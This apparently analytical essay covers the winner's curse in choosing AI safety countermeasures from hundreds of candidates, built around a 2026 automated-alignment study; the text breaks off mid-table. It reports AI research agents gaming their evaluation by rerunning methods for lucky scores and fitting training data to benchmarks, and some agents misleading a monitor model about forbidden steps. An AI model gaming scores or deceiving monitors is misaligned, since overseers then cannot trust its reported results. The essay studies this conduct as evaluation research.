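# Validating AI safety countermeasures chosen from many candidates

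## Why the best of many candidate fixes scores too high

When developers find that a language model lies under pressure, or helps with a crime because the request was framed as fiction, they try to stop it by changing the model's training or its surroundings. Such a change is called a countermeasure, or fix. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which fix will work, so researchers usually try several and keep the one that does best on a set of tests. AI agents can now propose, train and score fixes on their own, which has raised the number tried to hundreds. If a team tries 150 fixes for deception in this way and the best one passes, what has the team learned?

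We should expect the winning fix to work less well than its score suggests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran automated searches for such fixes in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They concede that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upward because it is the maximum of many noisy measurements. The expected size of this bias can be calculated, but the score can also be wrong for other reasons.

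### What the team's data can and cannot do

Each of the 150 fixes is a candidate. The test bed is everything that goes into a candidate's score: the models the team trains, the benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), the graders that mark the answers, and the rules for what counts as a pass. The search score is the score that the search is meant to raise.

Training data shape each candidate fix, and the team uses validation data to choose which one to keep. The team runs a confirmation test only after freezing that fix, using data that did not influence which fixes anyone proposed or chose.

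A benchmark called a "test set" becomes validation data once a team uses it to pick a winner, even if no model was trained on any of it. Chen and colleagues chose among their leading methods using a benchmark that they had not used in the search, so they call it a validation set and rely on a separate behavioural audit as the test.

In the opening example, everything the team knows about its winner comes from validation data.

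### The winner's curse

A single candidate's measured score is its true score plus noise. The true score here means the average the candidate would get on endlessly many items of the same kind, marked by the same graders. (Whether those are the right items and graders is a separate question.) The noise averages out to zero, so the measured score is right on average for a candidate that the team picked in advance.

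When a team picks the highest-scoring of many candidate fixes, that fix's score tends to overstate how well it works. A candidate reaches the top partly by being good and partly by being lucky, and the team can't tell from the score alone how much was luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst ranks projects by estimated value and recommends the top one. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

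*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves in two lines that the winner's measured score is, on average, at least as high as its true score. The winner has the highest measured score, so it measures at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose measured score is right on average. The winner's measured score is therefore, on average, at least the true score of the best candidate, which is at least the winner's own true score. The proof requires each candidate's measurement to be unbiased, but the measurements don't have to be normally distributed or independent of each other.

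To get a size, suppose that all N candidates are equally good and that their noise is independent and normally distributed. The overstatement is then the expected value of the largest of N normal draws. The chance that all N draws fall below a value x is Φ(x)^N, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1), with φ the normal density, and averaging over it gives

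expected maximum = ∫ x N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

If candidates' scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the expected highest score is about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for 5 candidates, 2.25 for 50 and 2.65 for 150, calculated by numerical integration. The common approximation √(2 ln N) is too high at these sizes (3.17 for 150 candidates).

If the team's benchmark has 200 items and every candidate's true honesty rate is 50%, the standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

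| Equally good candidates | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Overstatement on 200 items | Overstatement on 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 150 | 2.65 | 9.4 points | 4.7 points |

With the best of the 150 fixes, the model will appear honest on about 59% of items when its true rate is 50%. Researchers often report headroom closed, which is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a fix removes. If the untrained model also scores 50%, none of the fixes has had any effect, but the best one still appears to close 19% of the headroom.

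The table also shows that the overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 5 candidates to 150 little more than doubles it. Most of the overstatement comes from the first few dozen candidates, so a team that tried 20 fixes by hand has little reason to think it avoided the problem.

### Why the real figure is usually smaller

Nine points is close to a worst case because it assumes independent noise, and that assumption is nearly always false. All 150 candidates are scored on the same 200 items. If the benchmark happens to contain unusually easy items, every candidate's score goes up and none gets ahead of the others. Selection inflates the winner's score only through the part of the noise that differs between candidates.

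Smith and Winkler's illustration, which Ben-Haim reprints, has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always move together, both estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, so there is no bias. When any two candidates' errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. For the team with 150 candidates, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the overstatement from 9.4 points to 6.6.

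Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured something close to the correlation between candidates. They had language models rewrite their own task instructions, four rewrites per round, and recorded which items each rewrite got right. The difference between a rewrite and the instruction it would replace had a variance of roughly 0.03 to 0.2 per item, and about half of that was noise specific to the individual rewrite. In the example of 150 equal candidates and 200 items, those figures imply an overstatement of between 2 and 6 points. Because rewrites of one instruction are so similar, a search over quite different training methods would presumably produce an overstatement nearer the top of that range, or above it.

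Public leaderboards show the same reduction on a larger scale. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%. The formula for equally good, independent candidates would predict an overstatement of about 5 points, but they estimated 0.9. Part of the difference arises because the entries were tested on the same tasks and many had no real chance of ranking first.

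The 0.9 figure is not very reassuring, because it comes from a large set of 500 tasks and leaves out the noise from running the models again, since Xu and colleagues used responses already released. Across the 14 benchmarks they examined, the estimated overstatement of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest estimates both came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks, and one of those compared just seven models, so having few tasks matters more here than comparing many models.

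Shared noise also causes errors. If the untrained model scored unusually badly when the team measured its baseline, all 150 candidates will seem to improve on it. This kind of error is as likely to lower the apparent improvement as to raise it, so it adds nothing to the average bias. But it can throw off the result of a single search by several points, and trying more candidates does not average it away.

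### When some candidates really are better

So far we have assumed that every candidate is equally good, which would make the search pointless. Real differences between candidates can reduce the winner's curse but never increase it, as *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows for models scored on one shared validation set. This is because the winner's noise cannot be larger than the largest noise in the pool, and when all candidates are equal, the winner is the candidate with the largest noise.

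Real differences also make it possible to estimate how much of a winning margin is genuine. Let the candidates' true scores scatter around their average with variance τ², and let the noise have variance σ². True scores and noise are independent, so measured scores scatter with variance τ² + σ². The best straight-line prediction of a true score from a measured one has a slope equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the measured score. The covariance is just τ², because the noise has nothing to do with the true score. Hence

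best estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured score − average).

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor, which is the variance of true effects divided by the total variance. Animal breeders have used the same ratio for decades to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit.

In the 200-item benchmark example, suppose that the true scores of the 150 fixes have a standard deviation of 3 points, ignoring shared noise for simplicity. The noise still has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the shrinkage factor is 9 / (9 + 12.5), or 0.42. The top candidate will measure about 12.3 points above the average candidate. The best estimate of its true advantage is 0.42 times that, or 5.2 points, and the other 7.1 points are luck.

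A team can estimate τ from its own records by subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce from the variance of its measured scores. Hu and Tang tested this kind of statistical model by also scoring every candidate on 600 held-out items. With a 16-item selection set, the winner's real advantage over its round's average was between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage, depending on the task and the model. The shrinkage factor, computed with the help of the held-out data, came within 0.064 of the observed ratio on average across selection sets of 8 to 256 items. The factor was too high where a few disastrous rewrites widened the spread of scores. The same problem can arise with safety fixes, because some of them wreck the model, and a few such failures inflate τ and make the leading candidates look better separated than they are.

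They also looked at 72 first-round winners that their loops had adopted. With four candidates and 16 items, the measured gain exceeded the held-out gain by an average of 9.1 points. The gap was 3.2 points with 64 items and 0.1 with 256. The model predicted gaps of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. These averages make the model look slightly more accurate than it was, because its predictions for individual tasks were off by several points in both directions.

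### Choosing is not certifying

The top scorer is still the team's best bet, because shrinkage pulls every candidate towards the same average by the same factor and so leaves their order unchanged. In the example above, it is truly 5.2 points better than a candidate picked at random. With perfect foresight, the team could have picked one that was 8 points better than a random pick. Selecting on the noisy test therefore achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement, which is a good result for such a test.

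An option's estimated score can be too high even when it is the right choice. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for this in a correction to their 2006 paper, where a faulty simulation had made the bias look far too small. When three options have true values one standard error apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. At a spacing of two standard errors, the choice is right 92% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.21 standard errors.

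There are two exceptions to "pick the top scorer". If the team measured some candidates on fewer items than others, the noisier scores deserve more shrinkage, and the order can change. The other exception is the option of adopting nothing. Suppose that the average candidate makes the model 2 points worse, with the same spread and noise as before. Hu and Tang give the break-even point for independent noise, which is the average harm multiplied by σ²/τ². Here that is 2.8 points: a fix that measures 2 points better than the untrained model is more likely than not a step backwards. Harmful candidates on average are nothing exotic, since in their experiments only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on what they would have replaced. (Acceptance rules built on this idea did not, however, beat plain keep-if-better over whole runs in which the loop reused the same items.)

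Choosing the best candidate requires only a ranking, but certifying that it is good enough also depends on the size of its score. Suppose the team sets a pass mark so strict that a useless fix would clear it only once in a hundred tries. If the team tests 150 useless and independent fixes, the chance that at least one clears the mark is 1 − 0.99^150, or 78%. Shared test items lower that figure, but for the team in the opening example, a passing score is still weak evidence that the winner works. To find out whether it does, the team has to correct the score for the selection, using one of several formal statistical methods, or measure the winner again on something new.

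### Three ways for the score to be wrong

Chance in scoring is the error that the winner's curse feeds on. It covers the luck of which items the benchmark contains and of which answer the model happens to give, since language models sample their answers and can respond differently to the same question twice. More test items cure it, slowly. The overstatement falls with the square root of the number of items, so Xu and colleagues reckon on about four times as many tasks to halve it. To push the 9.4 points of the worked example below 1 point, the team would need some 17,500 items, for all 150 candidates. Testing only the frozen winner on 200 fresh items removes the selection bias entirely and leaves an ordinary standard error of 3.5 points. (The square-root rule also assumes that the team fixed its candidates before scoring them. A search that proposes new candidates in the light of earlier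 scores on the same items can fit itself to those items.)

A different error occurs when a fix fits only the particular test bed. Suppose every item in a deception benchmark casts the model as an employee whose boss wants it to lie. A fix that teaches the model to refuse workplace role-play would score very well, and its success would be real in the narrow sense used above, because the score would hold up on any number of new items of that kind. But the fix would not make the model more honest outside such role-play.

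Selection makes this problem worse, just as it does with luck. Some of the 150 candidates will happen to suit these benchmarks, this grader and this model, and those candidates will tend to score highest. Suppose all the candidates are equally good in general, but their effects on this one test bed differ independently with a standard deviation of 3 points. Even with unlimited items, the winner will appear 8 points better than the average candidate, and that whole margin will disappear on other test beds. Adding items doesn't help, because the team has in effect sampled only one test bed. It needs different benchmarks, graders and models that it didn't use in the search.

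The hardest error to find is a benchmark that does not measure the intended behaviour. For example, a benchmark might count a lie only when the model directly contradicts something it said earlier. A fix that makes the model vague would then appear to cure deception. Adding more items would not correct this error, and neither would a new benchmark with the same definition of a lie. Xu and colleagues say that their method deals only with the sampling of tasks, and that whether the score matters in deployment depends on how representative the benchmark is and on what its score means.

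Researchers disagree somewhat about how exposed automated searches are to this problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly believing that they have aligned a model. They think the danger lies in fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is a poor check. Chen and colleagues respond that their own task is comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a fix works. That seems only partly right, because the benchmarks measure only whether a fix raises the score. Somebody still has to judge whether a higher score means less deception, which is the kind of fuzzy task that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Chen and colleagues partly concede this when they call their evaluations only proxies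 for misalignment in deployment.

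## Anthropic's 2026 search over 1,601 training methods

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described ten automated searches in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI developer Anthropic. Each search looked for a training method that would stop a small language model from behaving unsafely in one particular way. The searches produced 1,601 methods, about 150 or more for most failures, similar to the team's 150 fixes in the opening example. The researchers withheld some of their data from the searches, so we can see how much of a winning method's score holds up on data the search didn't use.

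### How one search ran

The ten failures are all familiar and include deception (stating under pressure something the model knows to be false), sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request because of a trick in its wording), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes) and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the goal). For each failure, the researchers picked the open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had the most room to improve.

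A search began with a literature review, in which four AI agents wrote up published methods as recipes. Then five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same failure in parallel. Each agent went round this loop:

1. Read the survey and the shared leaderboard, search the web, and choose one idea.
2. Describe the idea in a short paper that contains no results. The system freezes the paper at this point.
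3. Submit the code to two monitor models. One rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the other rejects code that differs from the paper.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. Hand the trained model to a separate evaluator, which posts its scores for all five agents to see.

The agents ran for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. Freezing the papers stops an agent from inventing a rationale after it knows the result. It doesn't prevent the winner's curse, because the winning method is still chosen as the best of 150.

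The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks and the untrained model's score on each, but they never saw a test item. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, stored under a separate user account that the agents' processes had no permission to read. These precautions made it hard to copy the test. The agents could still fit the scored benchmarks indirectly, because the search was adaptive and they could learn a little from every posted score about what does well on those particular items.

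### How the evaluator turned results into one score

For each benchmark, the evaluator worked out the share of headroom closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. The search score is the geometric mean of these shares over the three to five benchmarks for that failure. (Multiply the n shares together and take the nth root.) A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% gets a search score of 40%, where an ordinary average would give it 57%. If any benchmark stays at or below its baseline, the whole score is zero. Chen and colleagues chose this formula to reward methods that improve every benchmark.

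The formula also makes the search more sensitive to luck on a method's weakest benchmark, so the search will tend to favour methods that got lucky there. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its search score was 26%, which implies about 8% on the third. On a 200-item benchmark with a baseline of 50%, one standard error is about 7% of the headroom. Measuring 15% on the third benchmark would have raised the search score to 32%, and measuring 1% would have cut it to 13%.

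The winners of the ten searches scored as follows.

| Failure | Model trained | Methods plotted | Winner's search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
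| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

(These counts come from the charts in the first version and add up to 1,660, slightly more than the 1,601 methods in the text. The difference is too small to matter here.)

To estimate what scores luck alone could produce, suppose that 150 methods all have no effect and that a failure has three benchmarks of 200 items, each with a baseline of 50%. The ordinary average of the three shares then has a standard error of about 4 points, so the highest of the 150 averages would typically be about 11%. A geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their ordinary mean, so the best score expected from luck is at most about 11%, and all ten winners scored well above that.

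The ceiling depends on the baselines. The researchers allowed benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored up to 90%, and when there is so little room to improve, the same sampling error makes up a much larger share of it. If all three baselines were 90%, the ceiling would be about 32%, which is above the sycophancy winner's score. Baselines that high seem unlikely, because the researchers looked for models with plenty of room to improve, but sycophancy is clearly the least secure of the ten.

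So most of these methods had a real effect on benchmark scores. This doesn't show how much each score overstates the method's effect, or whether the effect extends beyond those benchmarks.

### Which data chose the method and which tested it

The study used four kinds of data.

| Data | What the researchers used it for | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five named benchmarks per failure | Ranking every method during the search | Search score |
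| Three benchmarks of general ability | Disqualifying methods that clearly damaged the model | Gate |
| One hidden benchmark per failure | Choosing among the leading methods | Validation set |
| Conversations run with Petri | Auditing the chosen method | Confirmation test |

After each search, Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on the leaderboard and kept the one with the highest held-out score. This used the held-out benchmark as validation data, but the resulting bias is small. Picking the best of three equally good methods inflates the winner's score by only 0.85 standard errors, or about 3 points on 200 items.

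Anthropic also tested the chosen method on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original and found that the improvement persisted. But it measured this on the same held-out benchmark it had used to choose the method. A method that scored best because it happened to suit those items might well suit them again on a larger model. The result is therefore good evidence that the improvement transfers between models, but weaker evidence that it extends to new questions.

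Some held-out benchmarks differed from the search benchmarks much more than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark put the model in an unfamiliar setting, as an agent with tools. For power seeking, the researchers held back some of the text-adventure games from a benchmark that the search agents were already optimizing for, and for privacy violation they held back the questions about one European regulation. They also required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the search benchmarks. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction count as different mechanisms, for example, so the deception result covers only lying under pressure.

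### What ten wins in ten can support

One held-out result involves no selection on held-out scores. For each of the ten failures, the researchers compared the untrained model with the method ranked first on the leaderboard, regardless of which of the top three they later chose to study. The first-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten. The search never used those benchmarks, so a method's luck during the search could not help it here.

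A sign test measures the strength of this evidence using only which side won each comparison. If the top methods were as likely to hurt as to help, the probability of ten wins in ten would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1% (0.2% if ten losses count as equally surprising). So we can reject the idea that the winning methods were merely fitted to the search benchmarks and did nothing elsewhere.

However, ten comparisons can't establish that such methods always transfer. If the true chance of winning each comparison were 74%, all ten would still be wins about one time in twenty. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, because the study used only five target models for the ten failures, and two of the held-out benchmarks come from the same collection of games.

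The test doesn't measure effect size, because it counts an improvement of half a point the same as one of fifty. If every method truly raised its held-out score by one standard error of the difference, which is about 5 points for two scores on 200 items each, ten wins in ten would happen 18% of the time. Someone deciding whether a method makes a model safe enough needs to know the size of each improvement and its margin of error, which a count of wins doesn't provide.

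### The Petri audit

Petri is an open-source tool in which an AI model, the auditor, talks to another model to draw out bad behaviour, and a judge model rates the result. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge. The auditor invented a new scenario for each conversation, and the judge rated the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit their chosen method for each failure in conversations of one, three and five turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every combination of failure and conversation length, and the same was true for the larger models. Petri scores played no part in choosing the methods, so these results are free of the winner's curse. I think they are the study's most useful evidence that the fixes work outside the benchmarks, though the auditor's instructions point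 it at behaviour the benchmarks already measure. Claude models also did the research, policed it and judged the conversations, so a blind spot they share could affect every stage.

For two failures, the researchers also audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. They ranked all the methods that passed the gate and had a positive search score, chose four, and ran 100 three-turn conversations with each.

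| Place in the ranking | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method at the bottom of the deception ranking had a positive search score but made the model significantly less honest than no training. Audit scores improve greatly from the bottom of the ranking to the middle, then hardly change from there to the top. On prompt injection, the middle-ranked method produced an improvement of 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the top-ranked method.

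The winner did slightly worse than the middling method on deception, but the 95% intervals (5.65 ± 0.61 and 5.42 ± 0.64) mostly overlap. Combining them gives a difference of 0.2 ± 0.9 points, so the winner could be more than half a point safer than the middling method or a full point less safe.

Chen and colleagues offer three readings and say that they have not run the experiments that would separate them:

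- The search benchmarks may have a ceiling, beyond which higher scores stop corresponding to anything the audit measures.
- The best methods may already be close to the safest behaviour that such small models can reach with 30 minutes of training.
- Each further gain on the benchmarks may buy a smaller but still real gain in safety, so that returns diminish without ever stopping.

The second reading fits the prompt injection results fairly well, partly because the middling method had already reached 2.5 on a scale where the lowest score is 1. It fits the deception results less well, since a score of 5.7 leaves a lot of bad behaviour to remove.

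The winner's curse could also produce this pattern. Some of the winner's lead over the middling method on the search benchmarks is luck, which should not carry over to an audit. Still, luck is unlikely to fully explain the pattern when the winning scores are as high as 82% and 79%. With only one method audited at each rank, the middling methods may also have been unusually good for that rank.

Two extra searches suggest that the problem is not confined to these two failures. In both, agents could train only ideas that a judge model rated sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the restricted search's winner scored 34% on the search benchmarks, compared with 23% for the ordinary search's best result over a comparable number of methods. Yet it did worse than the ordinary winner under Petri and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two winners tied at 41%, but the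 restricted search's winner was far safer under Petri. Four searches are not many, but they give little reason to think that a few more points near the top of a leaderboard mean a safer model.

### Re-running a method for a lucky score

After the searches, Chen and colleagues had a monitor model read the record of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a stronger model check every suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and reasoned that rerunning was therefore rational.

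The agent was right about the lottery, because training involves random choices that make a method's score vary from run to run even on the same items. An agent that runs a method five times and posts the best result gains an average of 1.16 standard errors of this run-to-run noise, though the method is no better. In the shrinkage formula, the true scores of the five runs have zero variance, so the best estimate of the lucky run's advantage over the other four is zero.

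Running a method several times and averaging the results is good practice, because the average is more accurate than any single run. Repeated runs lead to selection on noise only when the researcher keeps just the highest result.

Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, and the researchers did not choose it. Among the other attempts, ten built training data to resemble a benchmark and eight tried to mislead the reviewing model about a forbidden step. Some attempts fell into more than one category.

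I suspect that the flagged re-runs account for less than half of the selection on noise in these searches. The agents could read and extend each other's code, and they tended to settle on one approach for each failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When two methods differ only in a trivial setting, keeping the one that scores higher is much the same as running one method twice and keeping the luckier result. No rule forbids this, so a monitor that looks for cheating shouldn't flag it.

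The progress curves don't show how much the agents gained by learning from earlier results. On average, a search reached about 80% of its final best score in its first quarter, and the researchers conclude that the early, exploratory phase is the productive one. But a search in which the agents learned nothing would produce a similar curve. If 150 scores were random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the best of the first 38 would average 81% of the best of all 150. The winning scores themselves are too high to be pure noise.

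### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The participants averaged 2.5 years in the field, could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and submitted 30 ideas in total. The researchers implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds, and scored it on the same benchmarks that the agents were optimizing for.

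| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea | Agents' winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Deception | 6 | 51% (68% for an idea that failed the gate) | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2% (15% for an idea that failed the gate) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23%, but failed the gate | 41% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |

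The agents won on all seven, but the margins are biased in their favour. Chen and colleagues concede that a best-of-150 score is biased upward, and the best of six human ideas has less of this bias because it is the maximum of far fewer scores.

On most of these failures the gap is too wide for selection to explain. The case I would worry about is sycophancy, where 14 points separate the two sides and the geometric mean makes the winner's score so sensitive to its weakest benchmark. Deception is also closer than it looks if we count the human idea that failed the gate, at 68% against 82%. (The human zeros need some care too, since a single benchmark that fails to improve is enough to cause one.)

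The bigger problem is that the agents and humans did different tasks. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again, while the humans submitted an idea and never learned how it did. A researcher who could have tried a dozen variants of the 68% deception idea might well have fixed its side effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and decline to call it a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, which seems fair to me.

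Anthropic's public summary has a chart with a less even comparison. It shows the agents closing 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%, but the 85% is the average of the winners from several searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Comparing each side's best would give 82% against 68%, or 51% with the gate applied. Averaging the winners doesn't remove the winner's curse either, because each winner's score is already too high. Anthropic warns in the summary that the humans could not iterate, but leaves out the warning about taking the best of 150.

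The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 10.9 hours across the seven failures. This average is probably also too low, because it measures the time until any noisy score first exceeds the human one. A few more hours would matter little in practice, because an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

Human ideas did not help as starting points either. The researchers ran 30 further searches that each began from one of the human ideas and 30 that began from scratch, and the two groups reached similar scores.

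A fairer contest would give both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback, then compare their chosen methods on a test that neither side had used. The Petri audit could have served as that test.

### What changed in the retitled version

By early September the paper had a new title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The word "Reliably" had gone, and the failures were now only the well-characterised ones, meaning those for which good benchmarks already exist. Several claims in the text became more modest too:

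| Subject | First version | Retitled version |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of the trained models | The methods preserve it | The methods largely preserve it |
| Human proposals, in the abstract | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides whether a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | Benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, in place of open-ended human judgement |

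The change to the claim about general ability was overdue, since the appendix to the first version already reported that the models had become worse at following instructions in all ten searches. The edition on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, where Chen, Wen and Kirchner kept the original title, uses both wordings, with "largely preserving" in the summary and "preserving" in the text below it.

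The new wording about benchmarks matters more here because it no longer implies that a benchmark conclusively shows whether a model has become more honest.

Both versions report the same results, including 82% for deception, ten wins on held-out benchmarks and the audit scores. The first version already included the admission about the best of 150. Neither version corrects the winning scores for selection, so both overstate how well the methods work by the same amount.

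## Searches scored on one benchmark or limited by pass/fail checks

A winning fix can be misleading even when luck contributed little to its score. Chen and colleagues report, in the appendices to their August 2026 paper, searches whose winners worked only on the benchmark the agents were trying to improve, and searches whose winners barely passed a check for side effects.

### Searches with a single benchmark

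In the main study, each search had to improve three to five benchmarks together. To find out whether that mattered, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection. They then retrained the winning method from its source code and scored it on the two other benchmarks from the main prompt-injection search. The winner closed 70.9% of the headroom on its own benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the other two. (A negative figure means that the model did worse than with no training.)

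Luck can't explain a gap that wide. On a 200-item benchmark with a 50% baseline, closing 70.9% of the headroom is about ten standard errors above zero, so the winner would almost certainly do well on new items of the same kind. The other two benchmarks weren't too hard for the model either, since the main search's winner scored 79% across all three.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same small model, Phi-4-mini, and each team tried to improve its score on one benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453, of which 405 passed the pass/fail checks. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three measures that the team had not worked on. For all three teams, the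 average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

That average is hard to interpret because it combines different kinds of score. The paper calls all three unseen scores refusal benchmarks, but according to a chart caption in the blog edition, one of them is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. A fix that makes the model refuse more of everything would raise the two jailbreak scores and lower that one, so the average could stay near zero even if some resistance to jailbreaks did transfer. However, for each team one score rose and two fell, so at least one of the jailbreak scores must have got worse, which is poor transfer even allowing for the problem with the average.

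Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should by default work on as many benchmarks as possible, because nobody can easily foresee which single benchmark would generalize. That seems right for finding a good fix, but each benchmark added to the search can no longer serve as an independent test of that fix.

### What a geometric mean can catch

The main searches scored candidates with a geometric mean rule, which would have given the prompt-injection winner zero. An ordinary average of its results (70.9%, −11.9% and 2.0%) would have been 20%, which looks like modest progress.

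The rule protects only against failures on the listed benchmarks, so it is more useful when they differ more. For deception, all three are parts of one collection, MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. A fix that happens to suit a quirk shared by all MASK items could raise all three scores. The deception search also had a held-out benchmark from another source, and a high score on it would be much better evidence of transfer than high scores on three parts of MASK.

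Noise can also give a positive score to a fix that should score zero. Suppose a fix closes 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and does nothing on the third, where the standard error is 7% of the headroom. The third result will be negative half the time, which gives the fix a score of zero, and positive the other half. A positive result of only 5% gives an overall score of 32%. If the agents try 150 variants of this fix, the highest result on the third benchmark will typically be about 19%, which gives a score of 49%, even though none of the variants has a real effect there.

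### Why the top scorer is often a false pass

The simplest way to make a model resist jailbreaks is to make it refuse nearly everything. Chen and colleagues therefore used an over-refusal gate, which rejects a method if the model refuses too many harmless requests. In the jailbreak experiment, the methods the gate rejected closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, while those it accepted closed 28.6% and 43.1%. The gate required the model to answer 58% of harmless prompts, but with the method that caused the most over-refusal, it answered only 6%.

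Candidates that break the limit therefore tend to score much higher than those that stay within it, so even a few mistakes by the gate matter a lot.

Suppose a team has 100 cautious fixes that respect the limit and 50 aggressive ones that break it, and every aggressive fix scores higher on safety than every cautious one. The pass/fail check has a 5% chance of being wrong about each fix. On average, 95 cautious fixes and 2.5 aggressive ones pass, so a fix picked at random from those that passed has only a 2.6% chance of breaking the limit. But the team picks the top scorer, which will be an aggressive fix if at least one passes. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

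Real candidates don't fall into two neat groups, but the result is similar when they vary more smoothly. Suppose 150 candidates have true over-refusal rates spaced evenly from three standard errors below the limit to three above it, and safety scores rise steadily with over-refusal. If the gate passes any candidate whose measured rate is below the limit, the median winner's true rate is about 1.5 standard errors above it.

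The selection has distorted the measurement of the side effect, and the team has to measure the side effect again on new data to find this out. Correcting the winner's safety score for selection would not reveal the problem, because that score may be accurate.

### The week-long searches on larger models

Chen and colleagues ran two much larger searches that show selection at a gate in practice. In each search, twelve Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for seven days with eight GPUs each. The agents trained GLM-4-32B in one search and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in the other. They had to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at the same time, and Petri scored every submission over 548 adversarial conversations.

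The judge model also rated over-refusal in each conversation from 1 (none, or clearly justified) to 10 (refusing a completely harmless request). The gate rejected a submission only if the 95% interval for its average rating lay entirely above the untrained model's interval. The gate line in this table is the top of the untrained model's interval.

| | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
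| Submissions rejected | 73 | 90 |
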